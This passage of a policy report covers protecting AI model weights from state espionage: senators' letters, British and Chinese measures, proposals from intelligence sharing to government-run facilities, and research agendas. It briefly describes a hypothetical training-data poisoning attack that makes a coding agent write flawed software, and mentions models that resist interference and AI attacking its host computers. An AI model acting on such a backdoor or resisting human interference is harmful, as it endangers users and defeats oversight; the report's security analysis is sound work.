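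The letters went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Several of these companies did not sign the September accord. Microsoft and Amazon run large data centres as well as developing AI.

Unlike a subpoena, a senator's letter can't force a company to answer. In its August risk report, Anthropic publicly answered part of the question about weights by admitting that its protections fell short against advanced state hackers. Detailed answers would be harder to publish, because a list of the people with access to weights would help a spy choose whom to approach.

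In their letters, the senators accuse the Chinese government of a long record of spying on American companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied involvement in other alleged hacking campaigns. The senators also cite Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing from Google, but a judge threw out the economic espionage counts four months after they wrote.

### Protecting labs in Britain and China

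Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where spying is easier to punish than it would be under American law. Britain's National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum of 14 years in prison for taking or disclosing a trade secret without permission on behalf of a foreign power. Prosecutors only have to show that the person ought reasonably to have known they were working for a foreign power, whereas American law requires proof of knowledge or intent. Britain's 2025 code of practice on AI cybersecurity, by contrast, is voluntary.

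China has restricted some of its AI experts' travel. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that the travelers would reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such controls make it harder for foreign agencies to approach researchers, but they could make the job less attractive.

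### Proposals for stronger government action

Labs may fail to protect their models because they don't know enough about the threat, can't pay for the right defences or have too little reason to use them. There may also be too little to deter a foreign state from stealing the models. The main proposals address different parts of this problem and would make labs depend on the government in different ways.

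| Proposal | Main failure it addresses | What labs would depend on the state for |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing classified intelligence | Missing knowledge | Warnings, and clearances for the staff who receive them |
| Publicly funded sprint to SL5 | Missing money, and some missing knowledge | Technology, testing and possibly buildings |
| Declared penalties for theft | Attackers' missing incentive to hold back | Identifying the thief and carrying out the threat |
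| Mandatory security levels | Labs' missing incentive | Permission to develop or use the most capable models |
| Government-run facilities | All three | Day-to-day access to their own models |

### Sharing classified intelligence

Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign state is planning to bribe a lab's staff or has found a flaw in software the lab uses. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA would help share more of this threat intelligence with frontier developers (*Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

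Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Sharing information is probably cheap compared with new buildings or chips. Nevo, who proposes a national security programme for AI, would add emergency warnings and faster clearances for key staff.

Many researchers from abroad would find it hard to get a security clearance, so a lab might learn that one of its teams was a target but be unable to tell that team why. Agencies may also hold back a warning that could expose a source. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it uses software flaws for its own spying. The US government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose, and the Senate bill would have the NSA study how well that process handles AI.

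Knowing more about a threat doesn't give a lab an incentive to act, as the years of staff warnings at OpenAI suggest. An official warning about a specific attack would be harder to ignore than a memo about a general danger, but a lab could still decide that the fix would take too long.

### A publicly funded sprint to SL5

Nevo argues that the US should develop the means to reach SL5 before it needs them. The White House would coordinate a two- to three-year effort across defence, energy, intelligence and science agencies. Some of the work would improve on the software and hardware labs already use. For example, the research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does, and other agencies would map the supply chain for AI chips to find parts that a hostile state could tamper with.

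Other work requires access that private companies don't have. The government would release some of its technology for tamper-proofing hardware. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state's attacks.

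Data centres are the largest cost. Nevo would start with a study and small prototypes that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a prototype could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help operate them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

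By the cost-benefit formula given earlier, a $30 billion programme would have to lower the probability of a theft by 60 percentage points to justify its cost if the theft did $50 billion of harm. If the theft did $500 billion of harm, a reduction of 6 points would be enough. Both harm figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate. A programme that protected several labs for years would need a smaller reduction for each model.

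Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion from its share sale, so it is fair to ask why taxpayers should pay. Nevo answers that companies bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model and saved it for a war, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. This is a good reason to fund research that every lab can use, but a weaker reason to build secure data centres for profitable companies, unless they pay rent or the government gets something else in return.

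A sprint also wouldn't make anyone use its results. Nevo says the government could later require companies to use them, reward those that do, or leave the choice to companies. Postponing that decision avoids slowing research now, which should make the programme easier for labs to accept. But SL5 would then protect a model only if someone recognised the danger and moved the model to a secure site before a spy copied it.

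In a paper by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked public–private partnerships on AI security sixth in importance. That isn't independent support for the sprint, because Nevo was a senior author of both works. The paper also discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that could gain business if governments adopted such partnerships.

### Declared penalties for theft

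The same experts put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage at the top of their list. A government would announce how it would punish a state that stole AI weights, such as by imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats or retaliating in cyberspace. This differs from threatening to sabotage another country's AI project, because the government would be punishing a theft rather than trying to stop a rival's progress. H.R. 8283, the bill on distillation, would apply a similar idea to copying a model through its answers.

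Leaving aside the cost of the operation, theft pays for a state if

s × V > a × P

where s is the chance of success, V is the value of the stolen model, a is the chance that the victim identifies the thief and responds, and P is the cost of the penalty to the thief. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to a state that has a 30% chance of stealing it. The expected gain is $6 billion. If there is a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty has to cost the thief more than $60 billion to deter it. At 50%, $12 billion is enough.

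Detection therefore matters at least as much as harsh threats. To punish a theft, the lab would have to notice it and share its records, and officials would have to identify the state behind it without revealing too much about their own spies. Officials would also have to carry out the threat even when they had other reasons not to. The White House spared DeepSeek from blacklisting before a summit with China, so a foreign state could reasonably conclude that the US might also let a theft go unpunished if the diplomatic timing was bad.

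A government making such a threat also has to define what it forbids. American agencies spy on other countries, so a promise to punish all spying on AI labs would look hypocritical and invite retaliation in kind. A narrower threat could cover stealing or altering weights but tolerate attempts to find out how far a lab had got. Rivals could then still reassure themselves about a lab's progress, but officials who found an intruder in its chat system might struggle to tell which kind of spying they had caught.

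### Mandatory security levels

A legal requirement would help with the competitive problem more directly. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold proposes sorting models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would stay largely unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose their safety tests and keep weights and new algorithms secret. The most dangerous models would need data centres that the government audits, staff with federal clearances, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

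In the earlier invented example of two competing labs, each earned $2 billion more by avoiding strong security, whatever the other did. A law could change that choice by making the expected penalty more than $2 billion. If regulators had only a 50% chance of catching a lab that broke the rules, the penalty itself would have to exceed $4 billion. California's limit of $1 million per violation is far too low in this example. A regulator could instead forbid a lab to train or release a model until the lab met the required security level, which would make breaking the rule much more expensive.

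Such a law has to specify which models belong in which tier. Arnold suggests looking at abilities such as strategic planning and acting without human direction, and at whether a model keeps pursuing its goals when someone tries to interfere. There is no agreed way to measure any of these, and a lab may not know how capable a model is until after training, when a spy may already have copied the weights. A safer rule would assign the tier before training, based on what the lab expects the model to do and how much computing power it plans to use.

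Another objection is that a national rule would slow American labs without binding Chinese ones, and so reduce a lead that Amodei estimates is seldom more than a year. But a successful theft could remove most of that lead at once. The argument for a mandate is therefore strongest for the few models that a state would most want to steal, and much weaker for ordinary commercial ones.

Arnold expects political resistance, and the administration's voluntary approach supports that forecast. Officials could also abuse this much power. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that they could claim a security problem to hold back a model they disliked on political grounds, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Jain was talking about the much weaker June order. A regulator that could stop a training run would have more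 power to abuse, so published criteria and a right to appeal in court would matter more.

### Government-run facilities

A government could go further and take charge of the most dangerous work. A House bill from June 2025 would have had the NSA consider when AI might need heavy government involvement, including a hypothetical plan for highly secure, government-run systems, according to Congress.wiki (2025). Section 6601, which Congress passed that December, orders similar guidance on theft but no such plan. Arnold thinks a full equivalent of the Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

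A government facility would address all three failures. It could use classified intelligence without passing it to a company, spend public money and put security ahead of sales. Bringing several labs' best models to one site could also weaken competition between the labs. But a spy could then find all the models in one place, and spies got into the Manhattan Project even though the military ran it.

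Losing people could be just as damaging, because many of the foreign-born experts American labs depend on might not get a clearance. Nevo's model avoids part of this problem, because a company could develop most of its technology elsewhere and use the government site only for its most sensitive models.

The government would also decide who could use those models and who could find out how it was using them. It could hide the work from Congress, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by giving a committee and independent inspectors full access before the facility opened.

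## What research on AI espionage has been proposed?

Proposals for laws and public spending on AI security assume that preventing theft would make the public safer. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, treat this as something to test. They wrote their list of research ideas shortly before RAND published its full 2024 study of model weights, and they give three reasons why security might matter:

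- Firms that don't fear theft may race less against each other.
- Terrorists and other non-state groups may find it harder to get models they could misuse.
- The US and its allies may keep their lead over China.

Barnard and Robertson thought all three were plausible but had seen no work that really tried to test them with case studies or historical data. They suggest five questions for social scientists:

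- Have any firms taken fewer safety precautions because they feared being hacked?
- Are there high-value targets, such as US nuclear command and control, that we can be confident nobody has hacked?
- How well do national security services deter cyberattacks?
- Have security services helped private firms defend themselves, how well did it work, and would they do the same for AI firms?
- Why are state hackers, particularly American and British ones, so much better at attacking than anyone else, and will that last as AI improves?

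The question about unbreached targets could matter most for labs. One well-documented system that had kept out the strongest states for decades would weaken the argument that no lab could protect its weights from those states. The question about state hackers is less useful, and Barnard and Robertson admit they have no good explanation for why the answer would matter. Neither had worked in AI governance research, and they say they are unqualified to write technical security questions.

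A reader's comment on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* challenges the argument that security reduces racing. It argues that without effective spying, each side would have to assume its rival was at least as advanced, and would spend as little as it could on safety. A good study would therefore have to measure both the fear of theft and the fear of falling behind.

### What other research agendas ask

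Espionage is a fairly new topic for AI governance researchers. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected 18 projects from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, none of them about spying or theft. The closest were about China's access to advanced chips and ways to let customers use a model without being able to reverse-engineer it. The collection describes computing power as easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, because chips are easier to detect and come from a concentrated supply chain.

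One of the 2021 projects, on nuclear safety in China, is relevant to the question about unbreached targets. It cites a 2013 warning by the US Defense Science Board that nobody had fully assessed how vulnerable the American nuclear command system was to a large cyberattack. The general in charge told Congress he knew of no significant vulnerability but added that "we don't know what we don't know". Nuclear command is therefore a poor example of a target known to be secure.

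MIRI's 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, covers espionage in much more detail. Among its roughly 400 questions, it asks:

- how often spies have got into important technology projects, and how common state and corporate espionage is in the industries most like AI
- how likely an adversary is to steal a frontier model's weights
- what laws now discourage companies from stealing AI secrets, and how strong they are
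- how much secure rooms for classified work slow down government projects
- how large the risk of secret AI projects is, and how governments could detect them
- whether strong security could do harm by hiding AI projects from other countries.

The agenda also suggests that governments and labs, which have more experience of state attackers, should study how to reach SL5. It suggests that the US government should study the history of international sabotage, because much of the evidence is probably classified. Protecting algorithmic secrets is among MIRI's favourite topics, but protecting weights is not, partly because MIRI thinks researchers have neglected the secrets more.

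MIRI wants an international halt to dangerous AI development and chose the questions in its research agenda with that in mind. Most of the espionage questions would be worth answering even if a halt were a bad idea. The agenda marks about 40% of its projects (roughly 160) as especially important, so it is less helpful for deciding where to start.

### How experts ranked the priorities

Gekker and colleagues had experts score 68 possible research projects. The researchers drew up an initial list of 60 with the help of five interviews. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work on each.

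They converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, then averaged them. Cost-effectiveness was

CE = I / (E × (n + 1))

where I is average importance, E is average effort and n is the number of existing projects with the same aim. With nine existing projects, for example, they assumed that a tenth would provide a tenth of the total benefit.

| Rank | Most important (points) | Most cost-effective (CE) |
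|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage (46.9) | Hub for security guides and training (2.29) |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents (46.8) | Specifications for elite test attacks (1.27) |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access (46.0) | Plans for responding to incidents (1.00) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.7) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |
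| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.0) | Study of how AI could attack its own host computers (0.65) |
| 6 | Public–private partnerships (38.5) | Sharing information about threats and incidents (0.59) |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies (36.8) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights (35.5) | Study of how AI's hacking skills could affect society (0.53) |
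| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties (35.2) | Agreed terminology (0.51) |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents (33.1) | Government-supported background checks (0.48) |

The lists differ mainly because the projects' costs vary much more than their importance. Confidential computing scored about five times as high on importance as the hub for guides and training, which scored 8.8 points. But dividing importance by cost-effectiveness, which accounts for effort and existing work, gives roughly 2,000 for confidential computing and about 4 for the hub, so the hub came first on cost-effectiveness. A funder with a small budget could reasonably start with the hub, although guides can't replace secure chips.

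The ranking is also fragile because the scoring makes a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4. Only one combination of whole-number ratings fits the average for deterrence, with nine people scoring it and four of them giving it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 36.9 and it would have fallen from first place to sixth. The experts also disagreed more about deterrence than about the average project. Confidential computing is a safer priority because its ratings were among the most consistent.

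The cost-effectiveness scores are also weaker for espionage research because Gekker and colleagues could count only the work they could find, and intelligence agencies and labs keep much of theirs secret. A project may look neglected even though an agency has been working on it for years.

Several authors could profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a security company that sells test attacks, assessments and audits to labs and governments, and two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for test attacks ranked second on cost-effectiveness. Auditing methods scored higher, at 1.74, but the published list omits them because they were already on the importance list.

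RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the method could favour the companies. RAND published the average importance and the cost-effectiveness of the leading projects, but not the effort scores or the counts of existing work, so readers can't recalculate the cost-effectiveness figures. The ratings came from the invited experts, and the two projects they considered most important, deterrence and sharing intelligence, are mostly jobs for governments. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to be cautious about the ratings for audits and test attacks in particular, but a weak reason to dismiss the whole ranking.

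The ranking also has a narrower purpose than Barnard and Robertson's list. The experts judged which projects would do most for AI security, so their answers can't show whether more security would make firms race less.

All of these agendas cover theft more than secret alteration of models. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company and work out how it filters its training data. They fill public code repositories with harmful examples that the filters miss. The company's next coding agent learns from these examples, and banks and government agencies unknowingly install the flawed software it writes. Limiting outgoing data would not stop this attack, because the officers never need to steal the model.

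### Which questions have partial answers?

Research published since these lists has made the most progress on how to protect a lab. The 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which Barnard and Robertson were waiting for, set out measures for protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did the same for algorithmic secrets in July 2026, which answers part of MIRI's question about how to secure them. They deliberately don't recommend a security level, and they don't measure how much the strictest measures would slow research, so MIRI's question about cost is still mostly open.

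RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of the problem of reaching SL5. It proposes special buildings for running finished models, divided into strictly separate parts. Devices called data diodes would let data flow in only one direction, and engineers would check mathematically that critical components behaved correctly. RAND says builders could start now with proven technology. But a lab also has to protect a model during training, when far more data moves between machines and engineers need to change the software often.

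*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) bears on MIRI's question about secret projects. It finds that AI research appears harder to detect than the activities past arms-control agreements covered. Only data centres and chips leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests interviewing researchers, watching what they publish, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its members to request such inspections, but none ever has. The paper also proposes research into lie detection, though the 2021 collection called polygraphs "notoriously inaccurate".

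There is less evidence on whether security has the benefits Barnard and Robertson describe. The economists' 2020 study of East German spying supports the idea that theft can narrow a technological lead, but it covers ordinary industry. The 2026 race experiment found that people's position in a race affected how often they chose unsafe development. Neither study shows whether fear of theft makes a firm less careful.

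### A study of fear and safety

A researcher could look for this effect in industries with long safety records, such as drug and chemical manufacturing. The data would be the dates on which companies announced that hackers had stolen their research, along with government inspection reports. When one company announces a theft, others developing similar products have reason to fear they will be next. The study would compare them with companies in the same industry that make unrelated products:

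effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A is the average number of safety violations per inspection at the companies with reason to worry, and B is the average at the others. The numbers 1 and 2 mean before and after the announcement. If violations rose from 2.0 to 2.6 in the first group and from 2.0 to 2.2 in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.4 extra violations per inspection. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that changed across the industry, such as stricter inspectors.

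The main obstacle is finding out why safety changed. The worried companies might have rushed their work or moved safety staff to computer security, and inspection reports would look the same in both cases. Confidential interviews, or internal documents disclosed in lawsuits, could help distinguish the two.

An experiment could test the motive more directly. Each participant would compete with a computer-controlled rival to develop a risky technology. The researcher would warn a random half of the participants that the rival might steal their progress. A random half of each group would also see the rival's progress, which would test the claim that secrecy makes people assume the worst.

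If 40% of the unwarned participants chose unsafe development, the researcher would need about 385 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among those warned. Detecting a 10-percentage-point change in the warning's effect when participants could see the rival's progress would take about four times as many people. The experiment would be cheap, but people playing for a few dollars may not behave like executives with billions at stake.

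### A study of how often spying becomes public

MIRI's question about how often spies succeed is hard to answer because the public record leaves out undetected thefts, but the files of a defunct intelligence service can include them. A historian could use the surviving Stasi records to list its informants in Western companies, then search court records and newspapers for those exposed before the East German state collapsed. As an invented example, if the files named 400 informants and the public had learned of 60, the chance of exposure would be 15%. At that rate, five thefts of model weights would have about a 44% chance of all remaining secret. The real numbers would give researchers a measured exposure rate for at least one spy service, where they now have to guess.

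The same files could show how well protection worked. The historian would first choose industrial and military projects from budgets or trade directories, without looking at the spy files, so that the sample would include projects no spy got into. The study could then compare projects that used security clearances and compartments with ordinary commercial ones. It would have to account for the Stasi trying harder to get into the projects it valued most.

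If the files showed no spies in 30 well-protected projects, the true rate of successful espionage against such projects could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the surviving files recorded only half of the successful operations, the upper limit would be about 19%.

The biggest obstacle is that the Stasi relied mainly on human informants, while many of today's spies break in through computer networks. The best recent evidence is in classified files. A researcher with a security clearance could calculate the rates inside an agency and publish only the totals, but readers would have to trust figures they couldn't check. The files would also omit any theft that neither the agency nor the victim had noticed, so the rates might be too low even if the researcher had complete access.
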